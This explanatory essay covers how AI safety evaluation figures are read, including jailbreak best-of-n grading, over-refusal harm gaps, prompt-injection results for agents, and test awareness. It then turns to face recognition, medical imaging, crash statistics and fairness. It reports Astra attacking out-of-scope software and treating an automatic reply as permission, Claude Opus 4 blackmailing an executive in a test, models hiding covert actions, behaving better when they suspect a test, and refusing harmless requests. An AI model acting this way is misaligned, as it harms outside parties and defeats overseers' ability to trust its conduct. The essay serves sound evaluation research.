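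| Grader | One answer per request | 100 answers per request |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 0% | 100% |
| Trained classifier | 0% | 80% |
| Qwen3 with written criteria | 0% | 50% |
| Informal inspection by an author | – | about 42% |

Keyword matching counts any answer without a listed refusal phrase as a success, so its 100% means only that every request produced at least one such answer. Some of the answers were incoherent text that contained words from the request. The 42% is based on one person's subjective judgements, but these agreed closely with Qwen3's verdicts in the cases Qwen3 had marked as successful.

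The zeros in the first column are compatible with the much higher figures in the second. Suppose that 21 of the 50 requests, or 42%, each had a 2% chance of producing a harmful answer on any attempt. A single round would contain no harmful answers about 65% of the time, but each of the 21 requests would have an 87% chance of producing at least one in 100 attempts. An evaluator who stopped after one round without harmful answers could easily have missed the problem.

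Repeated tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grader wrongly counts 1% of harmless answers as successes, and its errors are independent, then after 100 tries about 63% of the requests that received only harmless answers will count as successes. A grader that is accurate enough for single answers may therefore be useless when the test selects the best of 100. Nguyen and colleagues recommend validating the whole procedure, including the selection step.

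They also compared eight jailbreak methods on three small models. One translation-based method had the highest success rate by keyword matching (96.0%) and the lowest by Qwen3's verdicts (2.7%). With this method, 31 of one model's 50 answers merely translated the request back into English. The trained classifier was more lenient than Qwen3 on the translation method, at 62.7%, but stricter on another method, which it scored at 0% and Qwen3 scored at 37.3%. Readers therefore can't convert one grader's rates into another's with a fixed correction.

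A ranking also reversed when the number of attempts changed. On the model Vicuna, the rewriting method succeeded on 64% of requests and the DeepInception method on 32%. DeepInception had one attempt per request, while rewriting could generate up to 25 answers across five separate searches. When Nguyen and colleagues allowed each method at most five answers, DeepInception rose to 66% and rewriting fell to 16%. Rewriting also went from five searches to one, so the smaller number of answers may not explain the whole change. The study didn't repeat the full experiment or test whether its differences were statistically significant.

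Developers have begun to publish results by number of attempts. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) plots the defender's worst-case success rate against the number of attempts, n. The model succeeds only if it avoids unsafe assistance in all n attempts. The attackers in this test adapt to the model's replies over several turns, and OpenAI didn't use them to train Astra. The curve shows how quickly the protection weakens as an attacker keeps trying.

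For prompt injection, in which third-party text contains instructions meant to redirect the model, the card instead gives an average per query. The defender's success rate rose from 96.23% to 99.79%. If every query had the same chance of failure and the results were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 100 queries would fall from 98% to 19%. If the chance differs between kinds of attack, these figures are upper limits on the average, because the chance of at least one failure is a concave function of the failure rate per query. A company whose agent reads thousands of web pages a day would still want to know which kinds of attack account for the remaining 0.21%.

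### Harmless requests as a comparison

A model that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. To tell caution from indiscriminate refusal, an evaluator also has to send harmless requests in the same form. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) did this for a common kind of safety test that encodes requests in a way the model can still read. They used 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless ones on matching themes, so that a model couldn't separate the two sets by subject alone.

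They define the harm gap as the refusal rate for harmful requests minus the refusal rate for harmless ones. A gap of 100 points means the model refuses every harmful request and no harmless ones, and a gap of zero means it refuses both at the same rate.

| Model | Plain text: harmful refused | Plain text: harmless refused | Harm gap (points) | Encoded: harmful refused | Encoded: harmless refused | Harm gap (points) |
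|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 92% | 10% | 82 | 99% | 99% | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92% | 11% | 81 | 91% | 30% | 61 |
| Tülu-3-8B | 95% | 16% | 79 | 93% | 48% | 45 |
| Mistral-7B | 38% | 1% | 37 | 91% | 63% | 28 |

On a test with only encoded harmful requests, all four models would score between 91% and 99%, with Llama slightly ahead. But Llama refused harmless requests just as often. In plain text, the models' refusal rates for harmful requests differed by up to 57 percentage points, so the encoding removed most of the measurable difference between them.

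The harm gap should be reported with its two components. Mistral's gaps were fairly similar for plain-text and encoded requests (37 and 28 points), but it answered most of the harmful plain-text requests and refused most of the harmless encoded ones. The gaps alone don't show this change from too little refusal to too much.

With a second encoding, Llama's gap was 18 points and Qwen's was 77, so the gap depends on the combination of model and encoding. Mistral refused everything in this encoding, but it couldn't read the text, so its refusals don't show whether it can recognise harm. An evaluator has to check that the model can decode the text before interpreting a refusal.

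Leaving out harmless requests can also hide progress. Zhang and colleagues followed one model through the stages of a published training procedure. Its refusal rate for encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change too small to distinguish from chance. But its harm gap for encoded requests rose from 20 to 46 points because it refused fewer harmless ones. A developer who tested only harmful requests might have concluded that the training had no effect or had made the model slightly less safe.

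Harmless requests can also test the grader. A program meant to identify successful jailbreaks flagged between 61% and 70% of the answers to harmless requests with no attack. Zhang and colleagues therefore reported refusal rates instead of attack success rates.

All four models are small, and Zhang and colleagues take no position on whether a model should refuse all encoded text. A company might reasonably want it to, since few legitimate customers write that way. The model would then be safer but would also refuse harmless requests, and the company needs the rate for harmless requests to measure that loss. OpenAI's card for Astra makes a comparison of this kind by plotting the safe handling of harmful requests against helpfulness on legitimate ones.

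### Attack success and task success in agents

An agent that can't complete its work may also fail to complete an attack, so a low attack success rate can result from a lack of ability. *SkillSafetyBench* (Jin, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) reports both attack success and task completion for agents that use skills, which are packages of instructions and files for a particular kind of task. In each of 155 cases, the user asks for something legitimate, but someone has tampered with the skill or the files around it. A program then checks the files and records the agent leaves behind for signs of the unsafe action, and the original task's scoring shows whether the agent did the work.

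| Harness | Model | Attack success | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.5 | 41.8% | 42.6% |
| Codex | GLM-5.1 | 50.3% | 36.1% |
| Codex | MiniMax-M2.7 | 33.5% | 17.4% |
| Claude Code | Opus-4.6 | 15.5% | 40.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.1 | 33.5% | 37.4% |
| Claude Code | MiniMax-M2.7 | 34.2% | 20.6% |

MiniMax-M2.7 in Codex and GLM-5.1 in Claude Code had the same attack success rate, but GLM completed more than twice as many tasks. Opus-4.6 had the lowest attack success rate in the study and nearly the highest task success rate, so an inability to complete tasks doesn't explain its resistance to attacks. GLM's attack success rate was 16.8 points higher in Codex, while the choice of harness hardly affected MiniMax's.

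Separate averages for task completion and unsafe actions don't show how often both happened in the same run. For GPT-5.5 in Codex, the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and carried out the unsafe action could be anywhere from 0 to 41.8%. Jin and colleagues found that some attacks succeeded in runs that fully completed the task. Those cases are particularly worrying because a user who receives the expected result has little reason to look for damage.

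Task success under attack should also be compared with success without an attack. On a subset of 60 cases, GPT-5.4 in Codex completed 50.0% of the tasks with the original files and 31.7% after the files had been tampered with. An evaluator who saw only the 31.7% might blame the attack for all of the failures, even though the agent failed half of the tasks without one.

Success rates differed widely between kinds of attack, which the overall rate does not show. Across all the agents tested, attacks through misleading context succeeded 58.7% of the time, compared with 19.2% for attacks on the software environment in which the agent runs its code. For Gemini-3-Flash, the rates were 84.0% and 15.4%, and the overall rate was 48.4%. An organisation that tightly controls the software environment but lets agents read outside documents faces mostly misleading-context attacks.

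#### The names of tools

Changing a tool's name can change an attack success rate. In *Threat-Preserving Representation Sensitivity in Agent-Security Benchmarks*, Karamchandani, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues (2026) varied what the agent could read about the tools but kept the attacker's goal, the harmful action and the scoring rule the same. They did 28,904 runs on three benchmarks.

On the first benchmark, some tools had names that revealed their harmful purpose. Replacing these with neutral names raised the attack success rate by 11.67 points for GPT-5-mini and 13.21 points for Claude Haiku 4.5. On the second benchmark, where most names were already neutral, switching to more alarming names lowered the rate by 11.00 and 4.11 points, respectively. On the third, alarming names had no clear effect on the attack success rate for GPT-4o-mini, but its success rate on legitimate tasks that needed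 the renamed tool fell by 5.36 points.

Most of GPT-5-mini's 11.00-point shift on the second benchmark doesn't require the model to notice a threatening word, such as "poisoning", and become careful. A new neutral name with the same length and capitalisation as the alarming one produced 8.54 of those points.

How to use such a result depends on who chooses the tool's name in practice. An attacker who can name the tool will pick whatever works best, so the highest measured rate is the relevant one. If only the benchmark's designer chose the name, it is an arbitrary part of the test, and Karamchandani and colleagues recommend testing a controlled set of names instead of relying on one.

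### Safeguards and simulations

A commercial AI product usually has protections beyond the model itself, such as classifiers that block dangerous activity. Evaluators often turn these off to study the model alone. Readers can easily mistake the resulting failure rate for the product's.

In *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*, a 2026 study from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues placed OpenAI's models in simulations of difficult cybersecurity exercises. Internet access seemed to be available, and earlier attempts at the exercise had failed. The evaluators recorded whether each model attacked outside software projects that it had no permission to touch. Other language models simulated every tool's response, so the models being tested could not reach any real system.

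Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) puts the rate of completed attacks at 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.5 completed none, but it was tested in fewer scenarios. Souly and colleagues say they ran all the evaluations without cyber safeguards, which included turning off Astra's cyber classifiers. They think active safeguards would probably have blocked much of the behaviour.

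The 29.2% is therefore the rate for a model without safeguards in simulated scenarios that AISI wrote to bring out this behaviour. To estimate the rate with safeguards, a reader would also need the share of such attempts that the safeguards miss. If they missed 5%, the rate of completed attacks would fall to about 1.5%. But a miss rate from tests on human misuse might not apply to attacks the model devises itself, and a blocked model might try another method.

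The wording of the instructions had a large effect. In the ten scenarios that had most often produced violations in early testing, Astra acted against outside targets in 26 of 50 runs. When the evaluators added a sentence saying that anything not listed as in scope was out of scope, the number fell to 4 of 49. The absence of a human who could refuse permission also mattered. In the same ten scenarios, Astra asked for permission at least once in 82% of runs and always received an automatic message telling it to use its best judgement. It treated this message as permission in 44% of runs.

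Some of these conditions make the rate higher than in ordinary use, and others make it lower. Several runs ended at an early stage because the model had used up its allotted steps, so longer runs might have contained more completed attacks.

#### A ranking that depends on the test

AISI found that Astra attacked outside targets more than four times as often as Sol, but in OpenAI's own tests Astra behaved better than Sol. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal programming tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags as Sol for more severe misaligned behaviour. The commentary *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, published on the forum LessWrong, cites a much larger gap from a honeypot, a test that tempts the model to break a rule. Sol broke the rule 55.4% of the time and Astra never did. In tests that resembled ordinary office work, Astra was only two or three times better.

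According to the commentary, OpenAI had trained away particular failures without solving the underlying problem, and other explanations are hard to find. This would explain a large improvement on a familiar kind of test and a smaller one elsewhere. However, the tests differ in their scenarios, instructions, safeguards and grading, any of which could change the ranking. In September 2026, OpenAI revised the card to explain which evaluations it had constructed after training and how the honeypot related to the training. Readers need this information to judge the argument.

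#### When switching safeguards off is right

Testing a model without safeguards makes sense when evaluators want to know what it could do if the safeguards failed or someone stole the model. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes such a test from December 2026. GPT-6 Astra and its successor GPT-6.2 Astra took over a simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The models' safeguards were off, and the network also lacked some of its defences. No security team watched it, one of Windows' protections didn't run, and a faulty router setting gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

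The UK's National Cyber Security Centre called the result a significant step up, but warned against reading it as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation. Both statements are reasonable. A model that never succeeds under favourable conditions is unlikely to succeed under harder ones, but a model that does succeed may still fail when the test is made harder.

A single document can contain results from tests run with safeguards and tests run without them. OpenAI ran Astra's jailbreak tests and its benchmarks of difficult conversations without system-level safeguards, but tested its behaviour towards users under 18 with the protections for that age group in place. A table that combined these results would compare the model without safeguards to the model with some in place.

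### Evaluation awareness

A model that recognises a safety test may behave more safely or less safely as a result. Souly and colleagues name awareness of the simulation as the main limitation of their study and believe it may have caused some of Astra's violations. A model may be less cautious if it has identified the scenario as simulated and therefore harmless.

Agents have also behaved this way outside simulations. In an earlier test with live internet access, AISI ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times across several models. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people or organisations, for a total of 19 actions. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, and GPT-5.6 Sol, with its classifiers off, took the other 2. The challenge and the models differed from those in the simulation, so the result can't confirm the 29.2% figure. OpenAI reports that AISI hadn't told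 the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, and that AISI considers this a possible contributing cause. This is consistent with the simulation, where one clarifying sentence had a large effect.

#### What models state about the test

The simplest way to study test awareness is to sort the runs by what the model writes in its reasoning. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025), a study from the AI developer Anthropic, gave models access to the email of a fictional company. The messages revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. In one experiment, the researchers had Claude Opus 4 judge whether the scenario was real or an evaluation. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it said the situation was real and in 6.5% of those where it said it was in a test.

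*SayDo* (2026), a benchmark for models that control robots, reports a smaller difference in the same direction. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of episodes in which it voiced a suspicion that it was being tested, and in 39% of the others. On hazardous tasks where the models' reasoning was visible, they voiced this suspicion in 19% of episodes with a single exchange but only 6% of those in which they controlled the robot step by step. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be the correct response, but still carried out the dangerous instruction.

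Such comparisons can't establish that the belief caused the behaviour. The belief isn't assigned at random, and more careful reasoning in some runs might lead to both more suspicion and safer choices. The model might also settle on an action first and then describe the situation in a way that fits.

#### Changing the belief

A stronger method is to change the model's belief while keeping the scenario the same. Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a joint study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests models for deceptive behaviour. They first trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini not to take covert actions, such as hiding information from a user. In more than 180 test environments, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

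The trained models also mentioned more often that they might be in a test, so this awareness may have explained part of the improvement. To check, the researchers edited the models' written reasoning. The rate of covert actions fell when the reasoning treated the situation as a test and rose when it didn't. This is evidence that awareness of being tested reduces covert actions, so the fall to 0.4% isn't a reliable estimate of the change to expect in ordinary use.

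The effect of an intervention can depend on its wording. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a model trained to produce a recognisable marker, so that researchers can observe awareness the model doesn't mention. Telling the model that it was being evaluated made the marker more frequent, while telling it that it was not being evaluated reduced the marker to almost zero. Telling it that it was in deployment had a much weaker effect, perhaps because a developer can also evaluate a deployed model. An evaluator who used only the deployment wording might wrongly conclude that awareness hardly matters.

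The kind of test that a model suspects may matter too. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) describes how researchers altered Qwen3-32B's internal activity to make it more or less aware of being tested. They separated runs in which the model suspected a test of its abilities from runs in which it suspected a test of its safety. A model has a reason to comply with a dangerous request if it expects an ability test, but a reason to refuse if it expects a safety test. A single rate of awareness would combine the two. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) likewise compares six ways of measuring awareness in open models and finds that the results are barely correlated.

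#### Why a breakdown can't fill the gap

An evaluator might hope to remove the effect by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test. This works only if silence means that the model suspects nothing. Let u be the failure rate in the remaining runs, and let h be the share of those runs in which the model recognises the test without mentioning it. If the failure rate is a when the model is aware and r when it isn't, then

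u = h × a + (1 − h) × r

r = (u − h × a) / (1 − h)

For DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, u is 39%, and a is 24% if we assume that silent recognition has the same effect as stated suspicion. The failure rate without awareness is then 39% if h is 0, 44% if h is a quarter and 54% if h is a half. The test doesn't measure h, so we can't tell from its results which rate is right.

It has become harder to interpret what recent models leave out of their written reasoning. According to the AI publication Transformer, Astra mentioned being evaluated much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it generally writes down less of its reasoning. OpenAI reports in its card that Astra is better than Sol at controlling what it writes in its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information there. Apollo Research, which had early access to Astra, concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests "do not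 provide substantial evidence about the model's alignment or misalignment". OpenAI also warns in its revised card that observing no failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable across settings.

Even a correct value of r would describe only how the model behaves in test scenarios it doesn't recognise. The gap between test and use has a second part, Σ v_c (q_c − p_c), which depends on the model's performance in real use, q_c. A test measures only p_c. The evaluator can split the results by language, topic, task length or number of attempts, but every row still comes from a test. If a model recognised every test and always behaved well in response, every row would look good, and this consistency would seem to confirm that the model was safe. Regulators faced the same problem with some car engines, which emitted less during official tests than on the road.

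More realistic tests can narrow the gap. AISI built a tool that imitates real working environments, and in the study of Astra it had the simulating model go back and correct any of its own mistakes that Astra noticed. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* recommends rewriting test items in the style of ordinary use and adding control items. These steps make a model less likely to recognise a test, but an evaluator can measure the difference between p_c and q_c only by comparing test results with records of the system in use.

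## Records of systems in use

Some evidence about how AI systems perform in use comes from logs, such as crash reports. Audits of products on sale and trials with members of the public are closer to real use than benchmarks, but they are still tests.

### Face analysis

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, audited three commercial programs that label a face as male or female. They collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries and submitted them to products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++ in April and May 2017. Face++ made the system with 90% accuracy that Burnell and colleagues used as their main example.

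| System | Overall accuracy | Errors, darker-skinned women | Errors, darker-skinned men | Errors, lighter-skinned women | Errors, lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 93.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 90.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 87.9% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but at least 61% of each system's errors. Breaking down the results by skin type alone would have hidden much of this disparity. Face++ misclassified 16.5% of darker-skinned people overall, but its error rate was close to zero for darker-skinned men and above a third for darker-skinned women.

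The African portraits tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore analysed the South African portraits separately, because these were of good quality and included many people of both skin types. Microsoft's system misclassified 23.8% of the darker-skinned women in that group and nobody else. The researchers caution that skin colour may not be the only cause, since it may be correlated with facial features or styles of dress that were rare in the training data.

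In IJB-A, an older US government benchmark, only 4.4% of the people were darker-skinned women and 59.4% were lighter-skinned men. If the error rates in each group stayed the same, Microsoft's accuracy with that mix of people would be 97.8% instead of 93.7%, and IBM's would be 94.9% instead of 87.9%.

#### Recognising individuals

The results from 2017 are now out of date, and labelling a face as male or female is a different task from recognising a person. In face recognition, a program calculates how similar two photographs are and accepts them as showing the same person if the similarity exceeds a threshold. A false match occurs when the program accepts photographs of two different people, and a false non-match occurs when it rejects two photographs of the same person.

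NIST has tested face recognition algorithms for demographic differences since 2019, when its first report on the subject used 18.27 million images. The main result was that groups differed much more in false matches than in false non-matches. Many algorithms, but not all, had these differences.

NIST's *FRTE Demographics* has newer results, in tables last updated in March 2025. For each algorithm, NIST sets a single threshold that gives an overall false match rate of 3 in 100,000. It then calculates the rate by region of birth, age group and sex, comparing only people of the same sex, age group and region. The tables give each algorithm's lowest and highest rates and the ratio between them.

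*Face Recognition*, a 2026 presentation by NIST's Patrick Grother, reports one algorithm's false match rates for men aged 20 to 35. The algorithm wrongly matched pairs of men born in Poland about once in 24,000 comparisons and pairs born in Ghana about once in 1,550, 15 times as often. For many pairs of men from different parts of the world, the rate was around one in a million. An average over random pairs would include many of these easy comparisons, so it would be a poor guide to the risk from someone who borrows the passport of a man who looks like him.

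The difference grows when a program searches a list instead of comparing two photographs. Suppose a shop compares each visitor with a watchlist of 1,000 people from the visitor's own group, and the comparisons are independent. A man from Poland would have about a 4% chance of at least one false match, and a man from Ghana about 48%. NIST warns that some search algorithms don't make a series of separate comparisons, so an operator can't rely on this calculation and has to test the search itself.

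The two kinds of error also have different causes. False non-matches depend strongly on the quality of the photograph. Poor lighting can underexpose dark skin, and very tall or short people are photographed at an angle if nobody adjusts the camera. False matches differ between groups even when the photographs are excellent, possibly because the training data contained too few people from some groups. A better camera can therefore narrow the gap in false non-matches without closing the gap in false matches.

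Age can even change which of two groups a system recognises more accurately. According to Grother, men are generally easier to recognise than women, but not in their teens. When one algorithm searched for people ten years after they had been photographed as young teenagers, it missed 15.5% of the females and 22.3% of the males.

### Hidden subgroups in medical images

A hospital can break down a model's results by age or sex because it records both, but it may not record the image feature that causes the model to fail. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) uses the term hidden stratification for unrecognised subgroups that share such a feature.

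Their main example was detecting collapsed lungs in a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. They measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random image with the condition than to a random image without it. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. The model's overall AUC was 0.87. A radiologist who reviewed its errors noticed that many of the missed cases had no chest drain, the same dependence that Eriksson and colleagues describe. After the radiologist labelled the test images, the AUC was 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one.

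About 80% of the collapsed lungs in the test set had a drain, so the overall result mostly reflected performance on treated patients, although untreated patients are the ones whose lives may depend on the diagnosis.

Another model detected 98.1% of 643 hip fractures but only 90.0% of the 38 subtle ones. Subtle fractures made up 6% of the total but about a third of those the model missed. They are also the fractures doctors are most likely to want help with.

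Oakden-Rayner and colleagues compared three ways to find such subgroups. Experts can list and label the subgroups in advance, but they may leave one out. They can also examine a model's errors for patterns, as the radiologist did, but may overlook rare ones. Third, a program can group images that the model processes similarly. In the chest X-rays, this method found one group with many errors, where 17% of the cases had drains, and another with few errors, where 84% did. In a collection of bone and joint X-rays, it didn't separate the known subgroups well.

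More recent work still treats this as an open problem. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) points out that the information developers have about patients doesn't always correspond to clinically important failures. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) describes a difficulty with automatic grouping. Training encourages a model to ignore irrelevant differences between images, such as X-ray machine settings, so its internal representation may lack the information needed to find the affected images. Similar results in every recorded group are therefore only limited evidence that no weak group exists.

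### A medical model with and without its users

A model's accuracy can also fall because people use it differently than evaluators do. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), a randomised trial published in *Nature Medicine*, Bean, Payne and colleagues asked 1,298 people to read descriptions of medical cases, identify a relevant condition and decide what kind of care to seek. Some participants used one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used any other source they liked.

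When the researchers gave the case descriptions directly to the models, the models identified the condition in 95% of cases. Participants who used the models identified it in only 34%, no better than the control group. This drop of 61 percentage points is often quoted, but it applies only to identifying the condition. The drop was much smaller for the choice of care, from 56% to 44%.

*Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions* (Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2026) uses the trial's data to divide the fall into three steps.

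| Who describes the case, and whose answer counts | Correct condition | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors describe it in one message; the model's answer counts | 95% | – |
| Users describe it in one message; the model's answer counts | 83% | −12 |
| Users have a conversation with the model; the model's answer counts | 64% | −19 |
| Users have a conversation with the model; the user's answer counts | 34% | −30 |

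The model and the medical cases stay the same throughout. Users may leave out a symptom that a doctor would mention, and the conversation may go wrong. In the last step, the measure changes from the model's answer to the user's. A user can reject a correct suggestion or fail to recognise it among several others.

The size of each step depends on the order in which the changes are introduced. If Raman and colleagues had introduced conversations before user-written descriptions, the total would still be 31 points, but it might not have split into 12 and 19. They also caution that the figures come from a single study and may not apply elsewhere.

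A benchmark with realistic conversations could measure the first 31 points. Raman and colleagues argue that the other 30 require an experiment with people, because they depend on what users do with the answer. The trial was such an experiment, but its participants acted out written cases. People with real symptoms know more about how they feel and have more at stake, which could make the gap smaller or larger.

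Users' opinions of a system are not a reliable substitute for results. Raman and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Abaluck and co-authors looked at health workers who test patients for diseases such as malaria. Help from a language model led the workers to reconsider their decisions, and they thought more highly of the notes written with its help. But the model didn't make them better at choosing which patients to test.

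### Crashes per mile

Driver-assistance systems record large amounts of real use, but drivers decide when to switch them on. They use them mostly on motorways, where crashes per mile are rarer than in towns. In an invented example, cars crash once per million miles on motorways and three times per million miles on other roads, whether or not the assistance is on. If 90% of the assisted miles and 30% of the other miles are on motorways, the rates are

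assisted: 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 crashes per million miles

unassisted: 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 3 = 2.4 crashes per million miles

The system seems to halve the crash rate although it has no effect at all.

Goodall (2024), an independent transport researcher, adjusted Tesla's crash figures for road type and driver age in *Normalizing crash risk of partially automated vehicles under sparse data*. By Tesla's figures, cars using its Autopilot system had a 43% lower crash rate than Teslas with only simpler assistance. After Goodall adjusted for the share of motorway driving, the difference was 10%. Even that 10% may not be an effect of Autopilot, since drivers may also choose when to use it based on the weather or traffic. Goodall also estimated that adjusting for the age of Tesla drivers would raise the reported crash rates by 11% when comparing them with those of the general public.

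Waymo's driverless taxis avoid part of this problem because no driver chooses when to hand over control. Waymo's own researchers, Kusano and colleagues (2025), compared 56.7 million miles of driverless travel up to January 2025 with human driving in the same places, on the same types of road and in the same types of vehicle. The taxis' rate of intersection crashes with other vehicles that involved a reported injury was 96% lower. None of the eleven crash types was significantly more frequent for the taxis than for human drivers.

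This is a company study, although the crash reports came from a federal database. The human crash rate is also uncertain because police records omit many minor crashes, while Waymo had to report even slight ones. Researchers must therefore estimate how many human crashes are missing.

Deaths are too rare for 56.7 million miles to support a firm conclusion about them. Kalra and Paddock (2016), of the research organisation RAND, calculated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it is at least as safe as human drivers, who cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 54% chance of covering 56.7 million miles without a death. Breaking deaths down by road type or weather would require far more miles.

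### When groups differ for other reasons

Goodall and Waymo's researchers adjusted for differences in where cars drive. Comparisons between groups of people may need a similar adjustment, because groups can also differ in ways that affect a model's results. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Krones and colleagues (2021) warned that the way an evaluation is broken down by group affects its results and the conclusions people can draw from them.

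Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) argue in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that equal performance across groups is an unreliable sign of fairness. Even the best possible model can perform differently in two groups whose circumstances differ.

Suppose a model predicts an illness from a blood marker in two groups of people. In both groups, 5% of people with a low marker are ill, as are 60% of those with a raised marker. A raised marker is more common in group 2, perhaps because more of its members work with a harmful chemical. The most accurate rule is to predict illness whenever the marker is raised.

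| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| People with a low marker | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy for people with a low marker | 95% | 95% |
| Accuracy for people with a raised marker | 60% | 60% |
| Overall accuracy | 88% | 74% |
| Share of ill people whom the model identifies | 75% | 95% |

The model is 14 points less accurate for group 2, although it treats people with the same marker identically and no other rule based on the marker would be more accurate. It does better for group 2 on another common measure, the share of ill people it identifies. A developer could make the scores look fair by lowering group 1's accuracy to 74%, the same as group 2's, but this would give group 1 worse predictions than the marker allows and help nobody.

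Pfohl and colleagues control for the difference by reweighting the whole population to match each group. If 40% of the population had a low marker, as in group 2, the model's accuracy would be 74%, the same as its accuracy for group 2, so the marker explains the whole gap.

This adjustment can also hide a bad model. If the model ignored the marker and predicted that everyone was healthy, its accuracy would be 84% for group 1 and 62% for group 2. The reweighted comparison would again show no unexplained difference, because the model would still treat people with the same marker alike. But its accuracy would be below the best rule's by 4 points for group 1 and 12 points for group 2.

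The right adjustment depends on what causes what. The marker in the example reflects a cause of the illness. If the illness causes a symptom in the same way in both groups, a model that uses only the symptom identifies the same share of ill people in each group, but its positive predictions can be right more often in one. Suppose the model flags 90% of ill people and 10% of healthy ones. Half of its positive predictions are correct in a group where 10% of people are ill, and 90% are correct in a group where half are ill.

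Pfohl and colleagues tested their method on US census data, comparing racial and ethnic groups. Differences in the model's inputs explained much of the variation in performance when it predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, but generally not when it predicted public health insurance coverage. The data alone didn't reveal the causes. Pfohl and colleagues recommend that evaluators state their causal assumptions and use adjusted comparisons alongside ordinary breakdowns. They limit their argument to cases where accurate prediction serves the people concerned. The objection is probably weak against *Gender Shades*, since a person could easily label most of the portraits in every group.

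#### Selection bias

The comparison can fail completely if the records omit people for reasons connected with the outcome. Suppose everyone in group 1 sees a doctor, but visits are expensive for group 2, so all of its ill members go and only a quarter of its healthy members do. For every 1,000 people in group 2, the records contain 380 who are ill and 155 who are healthy. The original rule is right for 455 of these 535 people, or 85%, but for only 74% of the whole group. The gap between the groups therefore seems to be 3 points when it is really 14.

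Comparing people with the same marker wouldn't correct this. In the records, 86% of group 2's members with a raised marker are ill, compared with 60% in the whole group. A model trained on the records would learn the wrong risk and could still appear accurate when developers tested it on more records from the same source. They would need to know who was missing from the records to detect the problem.

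#### Incidents without denominators

Incident reports are an extreme case of selection because they cover only failures. Grother discusses Robert Williams in Michigan and Nijeer Parks in New Jersey, whom police wrongly arrested after face recognition searches. To calculate a rate of wrongful arrests, a researcher would also need to know how many searches the police ran and how many other mistakes never came to light.

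Such cases can still show how a failure happens. In some police investigations, the program returns a fixed number of candidates even if the person in the photograph isn't in the database. Every candidate is then wrong, and an investigator has to reject them all to avoid a wrongful arrest. Whether the investigator does so depends on their training, how tired they are, and the other evidence in the case, none of which is part of a test of the algorithm.

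## How blasting vibration limits came to depend on frequency

Homeowners near quarries and mines report cracked walls, but walls also crack as buildings settle and materials dry out, so complaints alone can't show whether blasting caused the damage. The US Bureau of Mines, a federal research agency, therefore looked for a level of ground vibration below which blasting doesn't damage houses. In 1962, its researchers recommended a single limit for all blasts. In 1980, the Bureau replaced it with limits that depend on the vibration's frequency, because the single limit had combined low- and high-frequency vibration, which affect houses very differently.

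### Velocity, displacement and resonance

Blasting limits usually refer to peak particle velocity, the highest speed that a point in the ground reaches as it moves back and forth. This is different from the speed at which the wave travels away from the blast. The American unit is inches per second (in/s), and 1 in/s is about 25 millimetres per second. Training material from the federal Office of Surface Mining, which regulates coal mines, compares these tiny movements to the thickness of writing paper.

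If the ground moves smoothly back and forth at frequency f, with a peak displacement d from its resting position, the peak velocity is

v = 2πfd

A velocity of 1 in/s means a displacement of 0.016 inches at 10 hertz but only 0.004 inches at 40 hertz. The larger displacement is more likely to crack a wall, because walls crack when one part moves too far relative to another.

Houses have natural frequencies, at which they sway most easily. When the ground shakes at or near one of these frequencies, the house's motion builds up, much as a swing goes higher when pushed at the right moments. This is called resonance, and it can make a house move faster than the ground beneath it.

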